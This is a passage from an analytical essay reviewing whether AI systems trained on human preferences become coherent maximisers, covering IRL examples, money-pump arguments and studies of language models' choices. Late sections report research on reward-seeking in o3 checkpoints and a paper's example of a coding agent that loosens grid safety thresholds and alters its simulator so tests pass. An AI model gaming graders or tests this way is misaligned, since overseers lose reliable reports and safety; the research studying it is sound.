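In step 2, "preferences" could mean a person's values, her choice rule or her policy, and step 4 does not follow from every one of these meanings. For example, in Kahneman and Tversky's gift problems, more people chose a certain $1,500 over a gamble when the wording presented the $1,500 as a gain than when it presented it as a loss. Suppose four machines learn from these answers, the two groups of respondents were the same size, and β is 1 wherever a machine uses it.

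| | Takes the certain $1,500 when it sounds like a gain | Takes it when it sounds like a loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 31% |
| Machine that copies their policy | 84% | 31% |
| Machine that learns the value of each final sum, then chooses by the Boltzmann formula | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Machine that learns the value of each final sum, then maximises | 100% | 100% |
| Machine that learns values that may depend on the wording, then maximises | 100% | 0% |

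The machine that copies the policy is as inconsistent as the people were. The two that value only final sums cannot represent the effect of the wording, so they learn the average answer, which favours the certain sum over the gamble by 0.3 points. If such a machine then maximises, it takes the certain sum every time, however the choice is worded, even though it learned from people whose answers changed with the wording.

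The last machine treats the wording of a question as part of the outcome. It gives the majority's answer to each question more reliably than people do. Most observers would call it biased, but it is an expected utility maximiser with an odd utility function. A machine can therefore learn a human bias as if it were a value and pursue it with perfect consistency.

Standard IRL produces maximisers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that IRL, RLHF and DPO all assume that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well, and that a machine can then optimise it. This attracted some researchers to IRL. Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning people's biases from data, told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that he had originally expected a superintelligent system to look like an expected utility maximiser, which left only its utility function to determine. IRL seemed a natural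 way to give it the right one. Shah therefore took up IRL to choose a maximiser's goal, not to stop it from maximising, though he no longer agrees with this reasoning.

In Shah and colleagues' system, the planner contained the person's biases. A machine acting on her behalf would optimise the learned reward function without her planner, which is the part that would have made it choose as she does.

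Step 4 therefore fails for standard IRL. It can hold for a machine that imitates people, such as a language model trained only to predict text. It can also hold to some extent for RLHF when a large penalty keeps the model close to the text predictor it started as.

### Generosity learned from a cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues' experiment is a good test of the argument because their machines took on something recognisably human. The researchers, at the University of Washington and San Diego State University, recruited 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, controlling a cook who had 60 seconds to make onion soups worth 10 points each. A second cook worked on the other side of the kitchen, where the onions were further from the stove, and called for help. The players did not know that a computer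 controlled this cook. They could leave an onion for it on a shared counter, but this took time away from making their own soups.

In the first round, White players shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino players shared 0.24. Players within each group varied by more than the gap between these averages, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28. The groups also differed in gender, among other things. Women made up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning affected behaviour too. Culture may not explain the whole difference, but a learner can still learn different preferences from the two groups as long as they behave differently.

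The researchers extracted 2,958 short sequences from the first round, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when she put it down. Only 476 ended with the onion on the shared counter. They fitted a reward function to each group's sequences, using a neural network version of maximum entropy IRL. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.08 to the agent that learned from White players and 0.27 to the agent that learned from Latino players. In six new kitchen layouts, with no further training, the reward function learned from Latino players still favoured sharing more than the one learned from White players.

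Oliveira and colleagues next used these numbers in a game about money. The agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent starts with 2. Both have expenses of 1 or 2 units at every step and receive occasional wages, which are lower for the poorer agent. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or give 1 unit away. It earns 1 point when it has money and 0.08 or 0.27 points when the other agent has some, and it loses 1 point if its own balance reaches zero.

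A simplified calculation, looking only one step ahead, shows how the agent decides. Suppose the poorer agent will run out of money unless it receives a unit now. Giving earns the richer agent 0.27 points with the numbers learned from Latino players, or 0.08 with those learned from White players, but makes it more likely to run out itself. Running out would lose it 2 points, because it would miss the 1 point for having money and also incur the penalty. Giving is therefore worthwhile if it raises that risk by less than 13.5 percentage points with the Latino players' numbers, or less than 4 percentage points with the White players' numbers. If the extra risk is 10 percentage points, an agent with the first set of numbers gives and an agent with the second does not, and both are maximising expected reward.

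The researchers used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total reward to expect from each action, to find each agent's full policy over 100 steps. The agent with the Latino players' numbers gave more often. The agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the other had run out. The more generous agent still maximises its reward, just as a selfish one would.

The agents did not pick up the human habit of returning favours. In the second round, the human players moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where a computer-controlled cook gave half of them onions. In the third round, those players shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first. The agents could not learn this habit because they learned only from the first round, and their description of the game contained nothing about past help.

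Three other features of the study call for caution. The researchers decided by hand that money in the second game corresponds to onions in the first. They paid every player the same $2, so sharing an onion reduced a player's score but not her pay. They also never asked people to play the money game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed in that game as the agents did.

### Whether a capable machine would stay incoherent

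A machine that copied a person's policy or choice rule would inherit their inconsistencies, at least at first. Naudé thinks it would eventually lose them. People and machines both have limited computing power, but people also have cognitive biases, which machines can unlearn. Naudé argues that error correction will inevitably push AI towards *machina economicus*, a mechanical version of the rational agent of economics. Omohundro made a similar prediction in 2008, writing that self-improving systems would "discover and eliminate their own irrationalities in ways that humans cannot".

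What counts as an error depends on the training objective. If training rewards a model for predicting a person accurately, the model scores worse whenever it is more consistent than she is, so correcting its errors makes it more like her. Naudé's prediction fits training that rewards success at a task. Many language models are trained in both ways, first to predict human text and then with rewards for good answers.

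The usual reason for thinking that a capable machine would get rid of its inconsistencies is that someone could exploit them. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off, even though it was willing to make each one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives an example with fruit. An agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Suppose it has an apple and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It swaps the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. It has an apple again but is 3 cents poorer, and the trader can start over.

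This shows that the agent has a reason to change, but not that it will. According to AI Impacts, something like four conditions would have to hold:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be spread over all its preferences.
- The likely losses are large enough to be worth preventing.
- The agent responds to them by becoming more coherent. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, since it preferred the result of every trade.
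- It is able to change its own preferences.

Katja Grace points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that an agent need not make itself coherent. Its makers may correct it, a training process may select more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes, which were the reason for the upgrade. If the user notices, she has a reason to fix or replace the assistant, even if the assistant never detects the problem.

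Grace does not know how strong this pressure is. It has not made people coherent over hundreds of thousands of years, although computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution far longer. It also acts only on inconsistencies that make the agent, its makers or its users lose something they care about. Step 5 is therefore doubtful for a machine that keeps trading in circles, but more plausible for one whose inconsistency never causes such a loss.

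### Coherence and goal-directedness

Shah has questioned whether coherence has much to do with the danger. In Grace's account, his argument starts from the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. Even the agent with the fruit might value the whole sequence of swaps, in the same way that someone who pays to fly to Paris and back gets something for her money even though she ends up where she began.

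If every possible machine maximises some utility function, we cannot predict how a machine will behave just from knowing that it maximises one. Shah is concerned with *goal-directed* systems, which consistently act to bring about particular outcomes and tend to gather resources along the way. The twitching robot is coherent, but it is not goal-directed and does not threaten anyone.

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely. Coherence also depends on what happens inside an agent, not just on what it does. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably move once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, an agent whose preferences conflict has a reason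 to change, even if an outsider could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

She also expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent treats a red ball as worth anything between 10 and 15 blue ones. If it becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to come to want one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less effort, as a company does when it stops cycling through chief executives with opposing plans. Grace calls these points plausible hypotheses and does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

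*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes a way to tell the two kinds of maximiser apart. A system counts as goal-directed if treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. The easiest way to predict a chess program is to ask what would help it win. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot just as well as one that models the entire world and a utility function, so the robot is not goal-directed.

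Shah replied that if this test shows that AI is dangerous, it shows the same of laptops. Many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that they have goals, but they have no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. The test's author answered that the test is also meant to explain why a mouse behaves like an agent, and that it would fail if it implied that mice are dangerous. On this view, a system is more dangerous when the best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser.

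This debate weakens the argument about learned preferences, because people are goal-directed without being coherent. Someone whose answer to the gift problems depends on the wording can still spend ten years building a company, and anyone who wants to predict what she will do next should ask what would help the company. A machine that learned all her inconsistencies could also learn her persistence. If the danger comes from goal-directedness, a machine can be dangerous without being a coherent maximiser.

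### Preferences with gaps

Thornley argues that people have misread the mathematics behind step 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses.

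That leaves the money pump arguments, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson develops in detail in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson claims to have found compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so his case for those axioms depends on it too.

Thornley describes a woman who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and who does not prefer either one. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of money would make her prefer that pile. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Her preferences are then incomplete, because she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Thornley calls this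 a *preferential gap*. An agent with even one such gap cannot be an expected utility maximiser, because a utility function would have to give the egg and the album either different numbers, which would mean she prefers one, or equal numbers, which would mean she is indifferent.

A trader can try to exploit the gap in two steps. The woman starts with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers her the album for both, and she may accept because she does not prefer what she has. The trader then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept again because she has no preference here either. If she makes both trades, she has the egg again but has lost the dollar.

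Thornley's solution is never to choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once she has given up the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Refusing does not go against her preferences, because she does not prefer the egg alone to the album. According to Thornley, this policy protects an agent from every money pump that exploits such gaps. Thornley also proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

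The policy does not solve the problem for the agent with circular tastes in fruit. After the agent has swapped its apple for a quince, the policy forbids it to accept a pear, because it prefers apples to pears and has already turned down an apple. But the agent also prefers pears to quinces, so it has to refuse a trade it wants. Circular preferences are therefore harder for a capable agent to keep than incomplete ones.

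One objection is that a woman who always refuses the egg after turning down the egg with a dollar then behaves exactly as if she preferred the album. That is true from that point on, but if the trader had begun by offering her only a choice between the album and the egg without the dollar, she could have taken either. Her choices depend on her history in a way that a fixed ranking of the three options cannot reproduce. But each option she turns down limits what she can choose later, so over time she may become harder to distinguish from someone with complete preferences.

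Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that maximising it is not enough to make an agent rational, since expected utility theory places no limits on what the agent wants. They suggest that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally, so that no single utility function represents them. If they and Thornley are right, a machine could become very capable without maximising expected utility, and step 5 could hold for a machine with incomplete preferences.

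But a machine that learns by the usual methods does not acquire such gaps, even from a person who has them. Suppose the woman makes each of three choices 100 times. She splits evenly between the egg and the album, and between the egg with a dollar and the album, but she always chooses the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula has to give each option one number. The best fit places the egg with a dollar 0.76 points above the album and the egg alone 0.76 points below it. A machine that maximised these rewards would always choose the album over the egg alone, but adding a dollar to the egg would make it always choose the egg, whereas the woman's choices stay evenly split.

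Her designers could preserve the gap by giving each option two numbers, one for money and one for sentiment, and counting an option as better only if it is higher on one and no lower on the other. The egg with a dollar then counts as better than the egg alone, but neither counts as better than the album. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend rewards of this kind, among other alternatives.

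## What measurements show: do trained models choose like people?

Language models offer a way to test the argument, because developers train them first on human-written text and then, in most cases, on people's judgements of their answers. A model can have any one of three properties without the others: it can predict what people will do, choose as people do when asked for its own choice, or choose coherently.

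In Kahneman and Tversky's gift problems, a perfect predictor would say that a person has an 84% chance of taking the certain $1,500 when it sounds like a gain, and a 31% chance when it sounds like a loss. A model that chose like people would itself take the certain sum about that often, while a coherent model would give the same answer to both questions. Just as a psychologist can predict a bias without sharing it, one model could predict people's choices perfectly and still make coherent choices itself.

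Base models only continue text, so for them predicting a choice and making one are almost the same task. Post-training can separate the two.

### Predicting individual responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of prediction. The test uses Psych-201, a dataset the researchers assembled from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything the person saw and each response, in order. A model reads the transcript up to a response, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the person's actual response.

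The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all responses, so lower is better. For the commuter who forgets her umbrella one grey morning in five, a model that puts the probability that she takes it at 80% every grey morning scores 0.50. A model that puts it at 99%, as if she were a near-perfect maximiser, scores 0.93, because each morning she forgets adds 4.6 to the total before averaging.

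Binz and colleagues compared base models from three openly available families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Post-trained models | How much worse than their base models (d) |
|---|---|
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Trained to reason | 0.14 |
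| Trained to process images | 0.07 |
| Instruction-following, Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-following, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-following, Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-following, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so even the largest of these gaps is slight. But the gaps are consistent, with the base model doing better in almost every direct comparison. The gap also grew with each generation of Qwen, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

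Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell after post-training, which overconfidence alone would not explain. In the commuter's case, the 80% model and the 99% model both rate the umbrella as the likelier choice, so both are right on 80% of mornings. Post-trained models must therefore sometimes rank a different answer first.

The losses were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to its predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

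### Repeated games, single games and lotteries

A second comparison gives a less uniform result. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) paired 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers and tested how well each predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, a buyer decides in each of 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's description of a product. In another, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other.

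The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and correlated it with what people did. They dropped model pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on those answers, or in which neither model predicted people even moderately well. They then repeated the comparison on one-round games and on choices between two lotteries.

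| Task | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-by-two games | 81 | 13 |
| One-round two-by-two games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 comparisons to 22 in the multi-round games but lost on the other two tasks. The result also reversed within the bargaining games, where post-trained models won the first round by 61 comparisons to 32 but lost from the second round on by 82 to 4. Prompt format does not explain the base models' advantage in multi-round games, which was still about five to one when both models received identical prompts.

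Shapira and colleagues think that post-training teaches a model what people approve of, which differs from what people do after someone cheats them. In a one-round game there is nothing to retaliate against, and people's choices are fairly close to the *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's (correlation 0.62). Post-trained models' predictions are closer to that equilibrium than base models' are (average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28), which helps them predict people's choices in games where people also play close to it.

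The win counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, since many of the pairs are different sizes of the same model and tend to have the same result. The people were also playing against language models or strategies derived from one, though they did not know this for certain. Still, the pattern held in all 23 model families, and the advantage of base models grew with model size.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training reduced the fit in every type of experiment, including risky choice. Part of the conflict may come from the scoring, because overconfidence doesn't necessarily lower a correlation, but Binz and colleagues' logarithmic measure penalises it severely. Suppose that 40%, 60% and 80% of people accept three gambles, and a model predicts 1%, 50% and 99%. The predictions correlate perfectly with the human figures, but their average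 logarithmic score is 1.16, worse than the 0.69 the model would get by predicting 50% every time.

The tests also differ in how much history they give the model. Psych-201 includes the person's earlier responses, so a model can do well by using that person's habits to predict the next response, much as in a multi-round game. In the lottery test, each model saw one isolated problem and had to predict how the average person would choose. This difference would fit the reversal between the first and second rounds of bargaining, although neither group has tested that explanation across both datasets.

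### Asking models for their own choices

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models from 2023 and 2024 to choose for themselves. They asked each model 16 classic questions, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as how much losses matter compared with gains, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely.

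They classed answers as rational, human-like or other. For the gift problems, they asked both questions in the same prompt. They counted choosing the certain sum in the first question and the gamble in the second as human-like, and choosing the certain sum both times as rational. They counted choosing the gamble both times as "other", although it is just as coherent as choosing the certain sum both times.

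| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older models did the reverse. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Larger models gave fewer rational answers to preference questions than smaller ones of the same generation, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The evidence for more human-like preferences is therefore stronger for newer models than for larger ones.

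The split between beliefs and preferences was imperfect. When the researchers showed models a graph of past values and asked for the next one, the large models extrapolated about as much as they should, while the smaller ones overestimated how long trends would last, as people do. The large models made the same mistake when asked to forecast five steps ahead.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF made newer models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. Their experiment cannot test this because it included no base models, and the newer models differed from the older ones in size, data and design as well as in their training on human feedback.

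For the same reason, Bini and colleagues' results contradict those of Binz and colleagues less than they first seem to. Bini and colleagues compared post-trained models with earlier or smaller post-trained models, while Binz and colleagues compared each post-trained model with its own base model. A new model may answer more like people than its predecessor because its base model is better, even if post-training removes more of that resemblance than it used to.

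"Human-like" also means something different in each study. A model that always gives the majority's answer is perfectly human-like in Bini and colleagues' classification, but it would be a poor predictor because it leaves out everyone who disagreed. Such a model resembles the machine that learned the effect of the wording as if it were a value and then maximised it.

Whether a question has a correct answer probably matters too. Developers can reward a model for getting a probability right, which would explain both the rational answers to belief questions and the large loss of fit that Binz and colleagues found in reasoning experiments. But there is no correct answer for them to reward on questions of preference, such as how much a person should dislike losing $10.

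The models in Bini and colleagues' study also predate models that reason at length before answering, and such reasoning seems to change preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason first. Offered a certain sum or a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average. It judged probabilities accurately and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. Coherence doesn't require following average payoffs this closely, since the axioms also allow caution.

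In other ways the model behaved like neither people nor a strictly rational optimiser. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it, but the model's selling price was lower than its buying price. It also nearly always avoided gambles with unknown odds. It needed less compensation for longer delays, though a larger version of the model did not.

Tak and colleagues could make the model act more emotionally, but this didn't reliably make it choose more like people. Frightened people gamble less, but when a prompt told the model to feel fear, it stopped gambling almost completely, however good the odds. Directly altering the model's internal activity produced smaller, more humanlike shifts, but worked less reliably.

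### Where the biases come from

A model can also acquire a human bias by reading about it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, the models read that people "were found to prefer 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas". This is almost no evidence about which currency people like, since 12 is more than 11. Both models still chose Tenits more often for themselves. When people's choices showed a real preference, the models copied it to a similar extent.

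The simulated participants copied less often when copying was expensive. In the version with a real preference, when a certain payment was worth as much as the alternative, 37.5% of them took it only if it was in the popular currency. When the payment was worth half as much as the alternative, 17% did.

In a later experiment, the researchers told the models how people had responded to coin tosses with possible gains and losses. If the people had been wary of losses, the models' choices became more loss-averse too. The effect did not differ significantly between descriptions of 10,583 people and of 43.

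One experiment gave models real scientific abstracts about *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Without an abstract, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. That ratio rose to 1.79 after an abstract reporting a ratio of 1.96 in people, and was 1.04 after one reporting almost no loss aversion. Qwen's ratio moved in the same direction but much less, between 1.05 and 1.17.

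This is partly because the instructions told the models to answer using only the information provided. But Bini and colleagues found something similar without that instruction. When they gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, the share of rational answers fell by about 29%.

Both results concern text in the prompt, so they don't show what the same text does during training. But they suggest that a model could come to choose like people without inferring what people want. If a model is loss-averse because it read about loss aversion, its human-like answers are weak evidence that it learned human values.

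### Are the choices coherent?

The current debate about coherence began with *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and fitted a utility to every outcome with a formula much like Bradley–Terry.

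They then looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. If a model decided each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of these sets would be circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% were. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities also predicted 92% of the comparisons that the researchers had held back, against 50.3% for a hypothetical model that answered at random.

Another test checked directly whether models' choices fit expected utility. If a model gives $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5. The average gap between a gamble's utility to the model and the value calculated from its outcomes was smaller in more capable models. This was also true for uncertain future events, where the model had to judge the probabilities itself.

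Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models discounted delayed rewards hyperbolically, as people do. This is the pattern that led the commuter to book a table at the café and then eat a doughnut. Models' preferences can therefore be consistent at any one moment and still change over time as people's do.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to make seven-rung ladders. A ladder about religious freedom might run from a country that bans most worship to one that protects all of it.

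The study compared every rung with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times. A model passes the test for a given ladder and alternative if it chooses each rung at least as often as any lower rung. Sixteen versions of various models passed 59.5% of these tests on average.

| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
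| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size did not explain these scores, since the middle-sized model in the GPT-5.4 family did best. Reasoning usually helped, though it made GLM-4.5 worse. The failures cannot come from misunderstanding the ladders, because the models picked the higher rung about 97% of the time when comparing two rungs directly.

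A model fails the test if its choices dip slightly at any point on the ladder, even if they otherwise rise steadily, as they mostly did. But a model that chooses the ladder's statement every time passes without showing any sensitivity to the rungs. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which had the highest score of all when it reasoned, even though its choices changed little from the bottom of the ladder to the top.

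The same problem affects what looks like the study's most relevant comparison, between the base version of GLM-4.5 and the post-trained models. The base model passed only 10.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence that post-training creates coherence, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by the exact probabilities it gave to each answer and the others by counting their choices. Counts often tie from one rung to the next, which is a pass, but exact probabilities almost never do, so even the smallest dip is a failure. If the rungs had no effect, only one ordering in 5,040 would pass by luck. The base model did far better than that, and its choices followed a rising curve as closely as most of the post-trained models' did.

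Models' moral choices are also only partly consistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each judged 12 sets of scenarios that pitted one moral principle against another. A single ranking of the principles could explain a model's choices in 36 of the 60 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with choices that fit a ranking in 10 of the 12 sets. Changing the severity of the scenarios or the order of the options could break the ranking.

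Tak and colleagues directly tested whether models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering violated the axioms less often than models that did not, and inducing emotion in the models reduced their compliance only slightly. Together with Binz and colleagues' result for reasoning models, this suggests that teaching models to reason makes them more coherent and worse at predicting people.

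### One test in full

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes tests with a firmer foundation. Each test checks whether a model's choices meet certain conditions, and a theorem shows that choices meet those conditions if and only if some utility function, some set of beliefs or both could explain them. Researchers don't have to supply correct answers, because the tests only compare a model's choices with one another.

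One test concerns shopping. Suppose a model has $10 a week to spend on fruit.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | $1 | $2 |
| Price of a pear | $2 | $1 |
| What the model buys | 2 apples, 4 pears | 4 apples, 2 pears |
| Amount spent | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of the other week's basket | $8 | $8 |

In week 1, the model bought the first basket when it could have bought the second and had $2 left for more fruit. If more fruit is always better, the first basket must have higher utility for the model. In week 2, it bought the second basket when it could have bought the first with $2 to spare, so the second must have higher utility. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both choices.

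With more weeks, the test also follows chains. Write x for the basket that a model buys in a given week and p for that week's prices. The basket x₁ is *revealed preferred* to x₂ if x₂ was affordable when the model bought x₁, or if a chain of such choices connects them. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* then requires that

p₂ · x₁ ≥ p₂ · x₂

The axiom requires that when the model bought the second basket, the first was at least as expensive. In the example it was cheaper, at $8 instead of $10, so the model fails. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy this axiom if and only if a utility function that rises with the amount of every good could have produced them. So if a model passes, no other test of the same choices can show that they are irrational in this sense.

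Afriat also defined an index to measure how serious a violation is, which a pass-or-fail test can't do. To calculate it, we assume that the model could have spent only a fraction e of its budget on the baskets it didn't choose, and find the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here the other basket costs 80% of the budget. With any smaller fraction, neither choice reveals a preference, so the index is 0.8. Andrews suggests treating the shortfall from 1, here 0.2, as a penalty that developers could use to measure incoherence or train it away.

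Andrews proposes the tests and reviews other researchers' results, but reports no new experiments. According to this review, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997, higher than people in comparable experiments. This result is less impressive because the study used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which gives a careless shopper little opportunity to choose inconsistently.

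Another test applies to beliefs. A model's probabilities are coherent only if no combination of bets priced at them guarantees a profit. If a model gives rain a probability of 30% and no rain 60%, someone can pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. She spends 90 cents and collects $1 either way. Andrews reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) found many such inconsistencies even in models that reason at length.

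A third test examines beliefs and preferences together by asking how a model would divide money between possible futures. The model passes only if one set of probabilities and one utility function for money can explain every division. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models. Mazeika and colleagues' results for lotteries do not show whether models would pass it.

The tests measure nothing about resemblance to people. A model that passed all three could have preferences that no human being has ever had.

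### Which stage of training is responsible

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on human preferences. Binz and colleagues' instruction-following models and Shapira and colleagues' post-trained models typically learned both from examples of good answers and from people's comparisons of answers. Mazeika and colleagues compared models by capability, and Tak and colleagues mostly compared models with and without reasoning. To separate the effects of each training stage, researchers would need to save a copy of the same model after each one and test every copy on the same human choices. The Olmo models are open enough for this, but Binz and colleagues report their results only by type of training, such as instruction-following or reasoning.

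The results for a model called Centaur show that the content of post-training matters. Centaur learned by imitating people's responses in some of the Psych-201 experiments. As one would expect, it then fitted human behaviour in new experiments better than before (average d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). Post-training makes a model more like people when it rewards predicting what people do, including their mistakes.

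Mazeika and colleagues came closer to training on preferences alone. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using language models to play people with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the assembly's preferences. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open-ended questions, it chose the option with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before this training and 30.0% afterwards. The training changed what the model preferred much more than how often it acted on its preferences. This is slight evidence against the idea that learned preferences weaken maximising, but it comes from one small model and simulated citizens.

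The clearest evidence comparing successive stages of training comes from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The result suggests that such training can turn a model towards whatever earns a high score, though the study does not measure coherence or resemblance to people.

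*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose that setting out proofs carefully earns reward in one kind of task out of ten, while working out what the grader will score highly earns reward in all ten. If the same amount of training is spread evenly over all ten kinds instead of proof tasks alone, the proof habit gets a tenth of the practice, while the habit of working out the grader gets as much as before. If the prediction is right, adding human comparisons to the mix would not necessarily make the system seek reward less, because a reward model's score is another reward it can seek.

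## Whether human-like choice would make an AI safer

Many people who find the argument about learned preferences reassuring assume that a machine that chose as people do would be safer than one that optimises. That assumption could be false even if all the argument's claims about coherence were true.

There is a good case that human-like choice would make an AI safer. People seldom push one goal to an extreme. A shopkeeper who wants more profit also wants to be home for dinner, and she never thinks of most of the strategies that a powerful optimiser would find. Other people know roughly how shopkeepers misbehave, and have auditors, contracts and laws to deal with it. A machine that acted like her would be easier to predict and supervise than one that used strategies nobody had seen before.

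*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a mathematical version of the worry about optimisers. A designer gives a machine a fixed reward function that scores outcomes but only approximates what she wants. A machine with no knowledge of the world, such as an untrained robot that falls over, does little harm, but a very capable one finds whatever outcome scores highest. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass.

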